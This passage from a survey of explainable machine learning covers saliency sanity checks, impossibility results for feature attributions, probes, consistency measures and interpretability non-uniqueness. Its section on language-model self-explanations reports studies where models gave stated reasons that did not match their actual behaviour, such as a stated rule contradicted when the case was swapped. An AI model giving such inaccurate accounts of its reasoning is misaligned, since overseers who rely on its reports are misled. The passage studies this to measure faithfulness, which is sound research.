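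With integrated gradients and the simpler product of gradient and input, the signs of the attributions became scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random, but their sizes still followed the outline of the bird, and the maps looked much like the originals. The sizes follow the outline because both methods multiply by the input. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels have the value 0, so with a black baseline their attributions are 0 whatever the weights are. A pixel of brightness 0.9 gets an attribution of 1.8 if the gradient there is 2, and −0.99 if a random network has a gradient of −1.1. The digit stands out in both cases, so a person looking at the map could take it as evidence that the network has found the digit.

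In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks as usual but shuffled the labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. The networks memorised the shuffled labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training data but doing no better than chance on new pictures. Gradients and GradCAM gave clearly different maps for these networks than for networks trained on the true labels. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the prediction. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no model, and found that some were strikingly similar.

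Not all gradient methods fail the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated it with eight methods and found that the maps changed under random weights for every method that leaves the gradients unmodified on the backward pass. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell close to zero once the last layer was randomized.

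Failing the test rules a method out for some purposes, since a map that is the same for a working network and a broken one can't help anyone find the fault. But passing it doesn't establish that a method is faithful, because a method that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator and output the noise would pass easily.

### A proof about attributions

An attribution method that does depend on the model can still mislead users about what they want to know. People often take a positive attribution for income to mean that a slightly higher income would raise the score, and a zero to mean that a small change in income would make no difference. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for a large family of methods these readings can be no better than guesses.

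The family consists of the methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, each feature's attribution is the same as if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

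An invented example with one feature shows how the proof works. Three models give a health score based on weekly hours of exercise. The person exercises for 5 hours, and the baseline is somebody who does none. Each model follows one straight line from 0 to 4 hours and another above 4 hours.

| Model | Score at 0 hours | Score at 4 hours | Score at 5 hours | Attribution to exercise | Effect of a little more exercise |
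|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 8 | 10 | 10 | raises the score |
| Second | 0 | 12 | 10 | 10 | lowers the score |
| Third | 20 | 8 | 10 | −10 | raises the score |

With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at 5 hours minus the score at 0. The first two models therefore get the same attribution, though one implies that the person should exercise more and the other implies the opposite. The first and third models are identical around 5 hours but get opposite attributions. By linearity, the example extends to models with many features, because adding any functions of the other features doesn't change the attribution to exercise.

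Now suppose that someone has a rule for deciding, from the attribution alone, whether more exercise raises or lowers the score. Call the rule's specificity the lowest probability with which it answers correctly for any model whose score rises, and its sensitivity the lowest probability with which it answers correctly for any model whose score falls. The first two models both present the rule with the number 10. If it says "falls" with probability p on seeing a 10, it is right with probability p about the second model and 1 − p about the first. Hence

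specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

and somebody who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin already achieves 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved this inequality for any two kinds of behaviour that one might want to tell apart near a given input, under two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, and the baseline must give some weight to values outside the neighbourhood in question. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions that behave in either way inside the neighbourhood and continue in straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second condition.

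The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that models like the second and third are rare. First, they studied a simple family of curves, a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. They proved that with a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 disagrees with the slope of the curve in at least a quarter of cases. Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range, and recorded whether raising it increased the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients predicted these results about as well as guessing. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method clearly beat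 guessing on the images.

Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of clinical trials for taking Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured benefit of a drug. The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because it needs a feature with a continuous range and a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't. The inference is still unsafe. If a criterion raises the result by 2 when applied alone and lowers it by 2 when applied with a second criterion, its Shapley value is zero, although it matters in both cases.

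The theorem does not apply to linear models, which don't satisfy its second condition and which all the common methods describe correctly. It also does not apply to gradients, because they are not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a gradient reliably shows whether a model is sensitive to a feature if the changes considered are small enough. Nothing in the theorem makes attributions false as comparisons with a reference case. In the example, the first and second models do both score the person 10 points higher than somebody who takes no exercise. A lender that must say why an applicant scored lower than a reference applicant needs this kind of comparison, but an applicant who wants to know what to change is asking a different question.

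Anyone who can run the model can also answer the second question directly, by changing the input and looking at the output. Suppose that a model's output changes by no more than L for each unit of change in a feature, and that one wants to detect any effect of size ε within a distance δ. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random trials detect it with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials are enough for a probability of 92%. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together, and answering the same question for ten features takes roughly 20,000. That is feasible for most models, but the method is impossible to use on the thousands of pixels in a photograph.

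*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time.

### What a local explanation rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether an attribution answers a particular question. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) asked in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* whether an explanation of a single prediction tells the recipient anything substantial about the model. An explanation can be faithful without doing so. If a bank explains a score of 540 by stating that the model's output was 540, the explanation is true but tells the recipient nothing more about the model.

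Their definition starts from what the recipient already knows, namely that the model f belongs to some class F of functions, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of questions. On learning the prediction f(x), the recipient can discard every function in F that gives a different output at x. On learning the explanation as well, the recipient can also discard every function that would have received a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the functions left after the second step form a less complex set than those left after the first. Günther and colleagues measure complexity by the ability to fit random labels. Draw n random inputs, give each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the function g in the set that matches the labels best. The complexity of the set, called its Rademacher complexity, is the average success of the best function:

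R(F) = E[ max over g in F of (1/n)·Σ σᵢ·g(xᵢ) ].

If a function is known to be a straight line, its gradient is as informative as an explanation can be. Infinitely many lines satisfy f(1) = 3, but only 2x + 1 also has slope 2. Suppose the class also contains lines with tiny ripples, such as f(x) = 2x + 0.001·sin(10,000x). This function never differs from 2x by more than 0.001, yet its slope at 0 is 12. In such a class, the slope at one point depends on the ripple there and gives no information about the overall trend. The gradient still rules out some functions, but the remaining ones can fit random labels as well as the full class could.

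Günther and colleagues proved results of this kind for four types of explanation, including anchors and counterfactual explanations. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above 30,000 and no missed payments", together with the share of cases satisfying it that get the same prediction. A counterfactual explanation is a similar input that gets a different prediction.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model may be | Informative if the model is known to be |
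|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, or any polynomial | a function whose slope is limited and changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP (interventional) | a decision tree of any depth | a tree with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor that holds in most but not all cases | a decision tree of any depth | a tree with a known maximum depth |
| Counterfactual | any differentiable function | a function whose output changes at a limited rate |

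The result for SHAP is more surprising than the one for gradients, since SHAP draws on the model's behaviour over much of the input space. The SHAP result holds even for models that add up one function per feature, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly, apart from a constant. But if those functions can change arbitrarily from one value to the next, the contribution of income at 31,000 cannot be inferred from its contribution at 30,000.

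In each row of the table, the explanation is the same in both columns, and only the recipient's knowledge of the model differs. A developer could therefore make an explanation informative by disclosing, for example, the maximum depth of the trees. The developer could also add information to the explanation itself. For any differentiable function whose slopes have a known limit, a gradient is informative if it comes with a guarantee that gradients change only slowly within a stated distance of the input. Günther and colleagues doubt that explanations without such additions could satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation.

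"Not informative" here means that a local explanation does not tell us how the model behaves as a whole. The gradient of the rippled line is still its true slope at 0, which is enough for someone interested only in minute changes at that point. Trained networks are also unlikely to be as erratic as the worst differentiable functions, but anyone who wants to rely on their being smoother needs evidence of it, which a local explanation does not provide.

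### What a probe can show

Researchers often study a network's internals by training a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a concept from the network's activations. For example, a probe might learn to tell from a language model's activations whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

The earlier network with hidden units h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2, whose output 2·h1 + 2·h2 equals 4·x1, is a counterexample. A probe that computes (h1 − h2)/2 recovers x2 exactly on every input, yet x2 has no influence on the output. Intervening on the activations confirms this. Adding 1 to h1 and subtracting 1 from h2 raises the probe's reading of x2 by 1 and leaves the network's output unchanged.

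A probe is an extrinsic explanation because the researcher chooses the concept and trains the classifier, and this gives it further ways to mislead. In the training data of the small example, x1 and x2 are always equal, so a probe that computes h1/2 predicts x2 perfectly there. At (1, 0), where x2 is 0, the probe outputs one half because it computes the average of the two inputs. A probe can also succeed on an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks with random weights already transform their inputs in ways that are useful for classification, so a probe's accuracy on a trained network means little unless it is compared with the same probe's accuracy on an untrained one. Even a large difference between the two shows only that training made the concept easier to read from the activations. To test whether the network uses the concept, researchers have to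 change the activations that carry it and check whether the output changes accordingly.

### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can answer a question and then explain its answer in words. This self-explanation comes from the same weights as the answer, but it is further output and is not read directly from the quantities that produced the answer. A model that writes "I rejected the application because of the candidate's degree" could have learned to write this from the explanations that people give, so its truth needs testing like that of any extrinsic explanation.

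*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) tests whether models' explanations of their own answers match their behavior. In one example, a model rejects a candidate for a software job, and the user asks for a small edit to the résumé that would change the answer. The model changes a biology degree to one in computer science. The experimenters then submit the edited résumé in a fresh conversation, so that the earlier exchange can't influence the result. If the model now accepts the candidate, the explanation passes. In two other versions of the test, the model either lists the words it could not answer without or blacks them out itself, and the explanation passes if the model answers "unknown" once those words are gone.

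The results for five open models of that time varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation. Edits by the largest model, Llama 2 70B, passed consistently only when the task was to judge whether a film review was positive. Its lists of important words did well on two other tasks, a simple reading exercise and a test of whether one text implies another. On film reviews, the much smaller Mistral 7B produced the best lists, and Falcon 40B was best at blacking out words. Rewording the requests to Llama 2 70B made little difference. Madsen and colleagues concluded that one cannot generally trust self-explanations, because success with one task or model doesn't carry over to another.

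Madsen and colleagues' check is lenient because a model could pass by blacking out the whole text, though they did not see this happen, or by changing far more than the detail that determined the original answer. They acknowledge that a failure is also limited evidence, since a different request might have produced a faithful explanation.

By 2026 some other established tests had become less useful. They planted a misleading hint in a question and checked whether the model admitted to following it, but newer models follow such hints less often. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured something else: whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, descriptions of cases from seven datasets. One task was to judge whether a patient has heart disease,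 and another was to decide whom a vehicle should hit in an unavoidable accident. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, acted as observers. Each saw a model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to a real case that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. There were 7,000 such pairs. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

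gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If observers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and observers' accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The average gain was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on the accident dilemmas.

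The explanations were still far from fully faithful. Between 5% and 15% of them misled all five observers into a wrong prediction, with a rate of about 15% for the smallest models and about 7% for the leading ones. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and explained that it would not actively intervene when the numbers were equal. When the experimenters swapped the men and women, it swerved. Some prediction errors are unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. But an observer who always knew the most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 35.6% and 34.9% with the explanations.

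A positive gain does not show that a model has reported its own reasoning, since any sensible explanation of the answer might help an observer. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family (Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, for example) that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced a larger gain in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But in every family the replacement explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the gain from the models' own (31.7% against 35.9% for GPT-5), so most of the benefit came from reasons that another capable model could supply without access to the first model's internal workings.

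The 2024 and 2026 results are compatible, because one study tested whether specific claims were true and the other tested whether explanations help on average. The studies used different models and tasks, so the difference between their results is not a measure of progress. Both examined only outputs, so an explanation could pass either test while describing the wrong internal steps. Mayne and colleagues add that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case, and that the models they tested had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons. Developers can train models to report on themselves more accurately, which may raise the figures.

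### A defence of partial explanations

The critics conclude, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin did in 2019, that explanations which only approximate a model are unreliable and that people should stop using them for important decisions. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) accepts much of the evidence but rejects this conclusion, at least for science. A completely accurate explanation of a complex model would be as hard to understand as the model, so any explanation that people can use must simplify. Scientists routinely rely on simplified models. Oh argues that a partly false explanation can be justified if its users know where it departs from the truth and test what it suggests against evidence, a view he calls bounded factivity.

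Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks to recognise the disease in images of pancreatic tissue and used attribution methods to see which parts of the images mattered. Researchers usually focus on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best network relied on other cell types and on nerve tissue. The attribution maps also highlighted fat cells. Klein and colleagues then measured the tissue directly and, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, found that the clusters of hormone-producing cells lay significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes.

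This is a good argument for using such explanations to generate hypotheses. But the evidence for the finding about fat cells comes from the measurements, which would have been just as convincing if the maps had misrepresented the network and drawn attention to the fat cells by luck. The study's success therefore does not show that the maps were faithful.

Oh defends post-hoc explanations but grants that they come without performance guarantees and do not fully capture what a model does. He leaves open how to measure whether an explanation stays within its bounds. He also argues that an interpretable model is only an approximation of the world, so both approaches involve some falsehood. That is true, but an extrinsic explanation adds a second approximation, of the model, and that one lacks a guarantee.

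The defence therefore depends on an independent check being available. Klein and colleagues could go back to the tissue, and a bank's auditor can run the model on altered applications. An applicant who receives a list of reasons but has no access to the model cannot run such a check, so an explanation that is justified only when somebody tests it is not yet justified for her.

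## Consistency and its several senses

People can compare explanations without running the model or knowing anything about it. If a bank's software gives an applicant different reasons for the same refusal in the morning and in the afternoon, she can tell that something is wrong. This makes consistency an attractive criterion, but only some differences count against the explanations. Explanations may differ because someone ran the same method twice, changed the input slightly, switched to another method or replaced the model with an equally accurate one.

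SHAP's consistency axiom and the property that Dasgupta and colleagues call consistency share the name, but neither measures agreement between explanations.

### Repeated runs on one input

LIME draws its altered copies at random, and Kernel SHAP usually works from a random sample of the possible subsets of features. A second run on the same input draws a different sample and can return different numbers. The natural measure is the variance of each feature's attribution over R runs,

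s²(i) = Σ ( φᵢ(r) − φ̄ᵢ )² / (R − 1), with r running from 1 to R,

where φᵢ(r) is the attribution to feature i in run r and φ̄ᵢ is its average over all the runs.

In the earlier credit example, the Shapley values are 30 for income and 20 for debts. Suppose a program estimates them from randomly drawn orderings. With one ordering, it reports either 20 for income and 30 for debts or 40 for income and 10 for debts, with equal probability, so half of all runs wrongly rank debts above income. With ten orderings, about 5% of runs still do. The standard deviation of the income estimate is 10/√n with n orderings, so it falls from 10 with one ordering to 1 with 100.

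LIME's variance also depends on whether the model is linear. An ordinary linear regression recovers a linear model exactly from any sufficiently varied set of perturbed copies of the input, so for f = 4·x1 it would return the same coefficients in every run. When the model is not linear, no linear function fits all the copies, and the best fit depends on which copies LIME draws.

Differences between runs are always a fault of the explanation, unless the model itself gives random outputs. The model, the input and the definition of the explanation stay the same, so the variation can only come from sampling, and more samples reduce it. Fixing the random seed makes every run draw the same sample, which removes the variation but not the error. For example, a seed that always put income first would give 20 and 30 every time.

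### Similar inputs

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that an explanation that is valid around a point should stay roughly constant nearby. Their measure is the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input,

L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x,

where the double bars stand for the ordinary length of a list of numbers. If moving the input by 0.05 changes the attributions from (0.5, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.5), the explanation has moved by 0.5 and the ratio is 10. Mathematicians call a function whose changes have such a limit Lipschitz continuous, and L(x) is a local Lipschitz estimate. No value of it is right for every purpose, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used it to compare methods. They looked for the worst nearby input with a search program that could make 200 attempts, or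 only 40 for the slower LIME and SHAP, so the true maximum may be higher than they found.

For a linear classifier with two inputs, both LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations. For a small neural network on the same data, their explanations varied considerably between neighbouring points. On handwritten digits, random noise that barely affected the network's confidence changed the explanations, sometimes dramatically for LIME and occlusion. In one test with photographs, a network gave the label "bull mastiff" a probability of 0.7308 for a picture of a dog and 0.7307 for an almost indistinguishable copy, but the two gradient maps were strikingly different. Overall, methods that alter the input were less stable than gradient-based methods.

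A more recent test shows how easily two senses of consistency are confused. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) trained three models to predict levels of malnutrition in Madagascar from 253 records. They added small random changes to 30 test cases and scored how similar the explanations stayed, with 1 meaning no change. SHAP scored 0.90 on a random forest and 0.98 on boosted trees, compared with 0.70 and 0.66 for LIME. On a neural network, SHAP scored 0.69 and LIME 0.74.

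Ralinirina and colleagues suggest that sampling is partly responsible, because SHAP has an exact algorithm for trees but has to sample for a neural network, as LIME does for every model. They did not test this, which they could have done by running each method several times on the unchanged input and measuring how much its explanations varied. The score of 0.98 may also be partly due to records where the boosted trees were nearly certain and SHAP gave every feature an attribution of zero, since explanations that stay at zero count as perfectly stable.

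An explanation can correctly change between two inputs even when the output barely does, because similar outputs do not show that the model treats both inputs alike. The rippled line from earlier, f(x) = 2x + 0.001·sin(10,000x), has a slope of 12 at x = 0 and −8 at x = 0.000314, although the output changes by less than 0.001. Both slopes are correct, yet the change in gradient divided by the distance between the inputs is about 64,000. Models can also change abruptly by design. If a lender uses one formula for applicants under 25 and another for everyone else, applicants aged 24 and 25 should get different explanations even if their scores are equal.

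Differences between the explanations of similar inputs are therefore a fault only where the model's behavior does not require them. Swapping the explanations is one way to check. If the explanation for x′ predicts the effects of small changes to x as well as x's own explanation does, the model's behavior does not require the two explanations to differ.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raised this problem themselves, using the example of an image classifier that relies on the object in the picture but also on background noise, which matters for some pictures and not for others. Someone debugging the classifier needs to know about the noise, but someone who wants to learn about both the classifier and the objects needs explanations that focus on what the classifier uses consistently. That person may even want the explanations to be more stable than the classifier. Such explanations gain stability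 by leaving out part of what the model does, which makes them less faithful.

SmoothGrad, a variant of the gradient method, adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the resulting explanation changes by at most M/(2σ) per unit of change in the input, where M is the largest gradient of the model and σ is the size of the noise. The same limit holds for C-LIME, a variant of LIME. For the rippled line with σ = 0.1, the limit is 12/0.2 = 60 and the averaged slope is almost exactly 2 everywhere. This average is more useful than the true slope for seeing the trend, but it is wrong about very small changes in the input. A large enough σ can produce any degree of stability, so a stable result is not very informative unless the reader knows how much smoothing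 was used.

### Different methods on one model

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who explain models as part of their work at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one explanation but counted against refusal according to another. All but one thought the sizes of attributions could not be compared across methods. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

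Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose one method assigns −5 to debts, +4 to income, +2 to age and +1 to savings, while another assigns −0.6 to debts, +0.5 to savings, +0.3 to income and −0.1 to age. Features are ranked by absolute value, and k, the number of top features compared, is 3.

| Measure | Definition | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that both lists contain | 2/3 |
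| Rank agreement | Share that both lists contain at the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both lists contain with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that both lists contain at the same position and with the same sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings of all chosen features | 0.4 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of features that both lists put in the same order | 4/6 |

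Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on tables, news articles and photographs. One of the tables, COMPAS, describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on more than one defendant, meaning that the two methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders. On news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. The researchers ran the methods that rely on sampling until the results settled, or with far more samples than usual, so sampling noise can explain little of the disagreement.

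An agreement score means little unless we know how much two unrelated explanations would agree. Some of the reported scores look better than they are. The COMPAS comparison, for example, used the top five of seven features. Any two such selections share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and two random selections would score 0.71 on average.

On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and the product of gradient and input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The rent model from earlier, 300 + 12·(floor area) − 40·(distance), shows how this can happen without any error. Its gradients are 12 and −40, so distance ranks first. For a flat of 50 square metres two kilometres from the centre, the products of gradient and input are 600 and −80, so floor area ranks first. Both rankings are true of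 the model, because the gradients compare the effects of an extra square metre and an extra kilometre, while the products compare what this flat's size and location contribute to its rent.

Disagreement can even arise within a single method. In the two-input example, the output of f = 4·x1 averages 2 over the training data and is 4 at (1, 1), so SHAP has 2 points to divide. If the program draws absent features independently of the known ones, knowing x1 raises the expected output from 2 to 4 and knowing x2 leaves it at 2. The Shapley values are then

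φ(1) = ½·(4 − 2) + ½·(4 − 2) = 2 and φ(2) = ½·(2 − 2) + ½·(4 − 4) = 0.

If the program instead draws absent features from cases that share the known values, knowing that x2 is 1 implies that x1 is 1 too, so x2 alone also raises the expected output to 4. The values become

φ(1) = ½·(4 − 2) + ½·(4 − 4) = 1 and φ(2) = ½·(4 − 2) + ½·(4 − 4) = 1.

Both calculations are exact, and each gives the same answer every time it is run. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the result (1, 1) is true to the data but not to the model.

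Disagreement between methods proves an error only if both are meant to measure the same quantity. When they aren't, the fault may lie in presenting their results as rival answers to one vague question, such as which features matter most. Krishna and colleagues suspect that some of the disagreement is real error, because methods disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on simpler models, and complex models are harder to approximate. Practitioners get little help in choosing between methods. When Krishna and colleagues showed them pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

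### Different models of equal accuracy

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. For a class F of possible models, the Rashomon set contains every model whose error is at most ε above the lowest error in the class:

{ g in F : error(g) ≤ lowest error + ε }.

The Rashomon set is named after Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In the two-input example, f = 4·x1 and g = 4·x2 both belong to the set even if ε is zero, because they give identical outputs on all the training data. A correct explanation would credit only x1 for f and only x2 for g. At the input (1, 1), SHAP gives attributions of (2, 0) for f and (0, 2) for g if it draws absent features independently. If it draws them conditionally, it gives attributions of (1, 1) for both. The conditional version is therefore perfectly consistent across the two models, but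 only because it does not distinguish a model that ignores x2 from one that ignores x1.

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, measured how far explanations change when one trains the same network again. They varied only the random seed, the order of the training examples or the dropout rate, which sets how many units training switches off at random. Then they explained two of the resulting models on the same inputs and trained a simple classifier to tell from an explanation which model it belonged to. If the classifier is right with probability M, the consistency of the two models is

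C = 1 − 2·|M − 0.5|,

and the consistency of an architecture is the average over pairs. When the classifier can only guess, M is 0.5 and C is 1. When it is always right, C is 0.

With SHAP explanations, networks for recognising handwritten digits scored between 0 and 0.07, and an ensemble of ten networks scored 0.22. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, scored 0.94. The paper's summary compares the 0.94 with 0.33 for a neural network, but that network classified chest X-rays, so the gap on digits alone is wider. The digit networks were all at least 95% accurate, slightly more accurate than the support vector machine.

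A score near 0 means only that the explanations are distinguishable, not that they disagree completely. If one model's explanations always gave a single pixel slightly more weight, the classifier could learn to recognise them by that pixel. Watson and colleagues wanted a measure that would pick up small differences, and theirs does, but it does not show how large the differences are. They also published maps of the differences on X-rays, which covered the lungs and heart as well as the background. These maps are better evidence than the score that retraining changed something important.

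Watson and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the models rather than the explanation methods. Consistency correlated only weakly with two measures of explanation quality, one of them infidelity, and the middle layers of retrained networks differed much more than their final layers. Training the support vector machine has a single best solution, so reordering the examples yields practically the same model, and SHAP then gave nearly the same explanations. If SHAP had caused most of the inconsistency, these explanations should have been inconsistent too. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that their argument depends on the explanations being faithful.

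Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, also compared retrained networks, but took into account whether their predictions were right. They divided the training images into five parts and trained five networks, leaving out a different part each time. For each image, they compared the explanation from the network that was not trained on it with those from the four that were. The distance between two explanations was 1 − |ρ|, where ρ is the rank correlation of their pixels. They put the distance in a set S^= if both networks classified the image correctly, and in a set S^≠ if only one did.

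Their first measure, mean generalisability or MeGe, is

MeGe = 1 / (1 + average distance in S⁼).

It is 1 if leaving an image out of training makes no difference to its explanation. The second, relative consistency or ReCo, starts from the idea that the same explanation should not support contradictory predictions, so distances in S^≠ should be larger than those in S⁼. For a threshold γ, let P(γ) be the share of distances up to γ that come from S⁼, and Q(γ) the share of distances above γ that come from S^≠. Then

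ReCo = max over γ of P(γ) + Q(γ) − 1,

which is 1 if some threshold separates the two sets perfectly.

Because the distance uses the absolute value of ρ, MeGe would treat opposite explanations of f and g as identical. In the two-input example, the explanations (2, 0) and (0, 2) rank the inputs in opposite orders, so ρ is −1 and the distance is 0. An exact reversal is unlikely across thousands of pixels, but the measure does not penalise explanations for being opposites. Fel and colleagues also warn that integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input can get higher MeGe scores merely because both multiply by the image, which is the same for every network.

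Fel and colleagues found that MeGe and ReCo fell when they damaged networks by adding noise to the weights or training on wrong labels, but a standard fidelity score barely changed. They conclude that high fidelity is not enough for trustworthy explanations, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the point. The result is a reason to want better models but hardly a criticism of fidelity, because a faithful explanation of a damaged network should reveal its erratic behaviour. A low MeGe or ReCo score can therefore accurately reflect a flaw in the model.

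The type of network made a large difference. Fel and colleagues trained ordinary networks and 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does, to classify small photographs into ten categories. Both kinds were about 78% accurate.

| Explanation method | ReCo, ordinary network | ReCo, 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.15 | 0.90 |
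| Plain gradients | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Gradient times input | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| GradCAM | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GradCAM++ | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| RISE | 0.52 | 0.84 |

RISE hides random parts of an image and credits the parts that were visible when the model's score was high. MeGe also rose for every method except GradCAM++, a variant of GradCAM. SmoothGrad was among the less consistent methods on ordinary networks but the most consistent on 1-Lipschitz ones, so a ranking of methods by consistency may hold for only one type of network. The experiment does not show why the MeGe scores rose. Restricting the slopes may make explanations less erratic, or it may make training produce more similar networks.

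Findings about how much explanation methods disagree carry over only partly from one model to another, even when the models are equally good. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) ranked methods by how strongly they disagreed and compared the rankings across models. The correlation averaged about 0.65 when disagreement meant different top features, and 0.57 for differences in sign on one dataset. These averages include only pairs of models with a statistically significant correlation, so they may be too high.

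If two models work differently inside, their explanations can differ without either being wrong. This is also true of intrinsic explanations, since equally accurate linear models can have different coefficients. A lender that retrains its model every year may give two similar applicants different reasons in successive years, and both notices may be true. The applicants would still be right to find this unsatisfactory, but the arbitrariness comes from the lender's choice of model, and a more consistent explanation method would only hide it.

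### Several explanations of one network

Inconsistency between models would be easier to accept if each model had one correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the standards of mechanistic interpretability guarantee a single explanation. They used networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs a and b is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. One way is to compute "a or b" and "a and b", then check whether the first is true and the second false. Another is to compute "a but not b" and "b but not a", then check whether either is true.

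Researchers look for such steps in two ways. They can start with the network, find a part of it (a circuit) that reproduces the output by itself, and interpret the circuit's units as logical operations. Or they can start with a candidate algorithm and search the network for activations that correspond to its intermediate values. To test a match, they change an intermediate value in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and compare the outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these changes after which the outputs agree.

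Neither approach produced a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that computed XOR perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each circuit. When they began with just two candidate algorithms, both achieved perfect accuracy in the same network, each at more than one location.

Some of this may be harmless, because if a network has spare parts that each compute XOR, several circuits can be correct partial accounts of it. But redundancy cannot explain why one circuit has several interpretations. In that case, the criteria are too weak to determine which steps the network takes. This is more worrying than the Rashomon effect because the model stays the same and the tests examine internal activations as well as outputs. The evidence comes from tiny networks and logical functions, and nobody can enumerate all the candidate explanations in a large model to see whether the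 problem shrinks or grows.

Méloux and colleagues describe several possible responses. One is to stop demanding a unique explanation and accept any that lets people predict or control the model. Others are to adopt stricter criteria or to require an explanation to pass several complementary tests. The first would suit an engineer who wants to correct a model's behaviour, but not an auditor who must establish whether a model uses a forbidden variable, because two explanations that work equally well might differ on whether it does.

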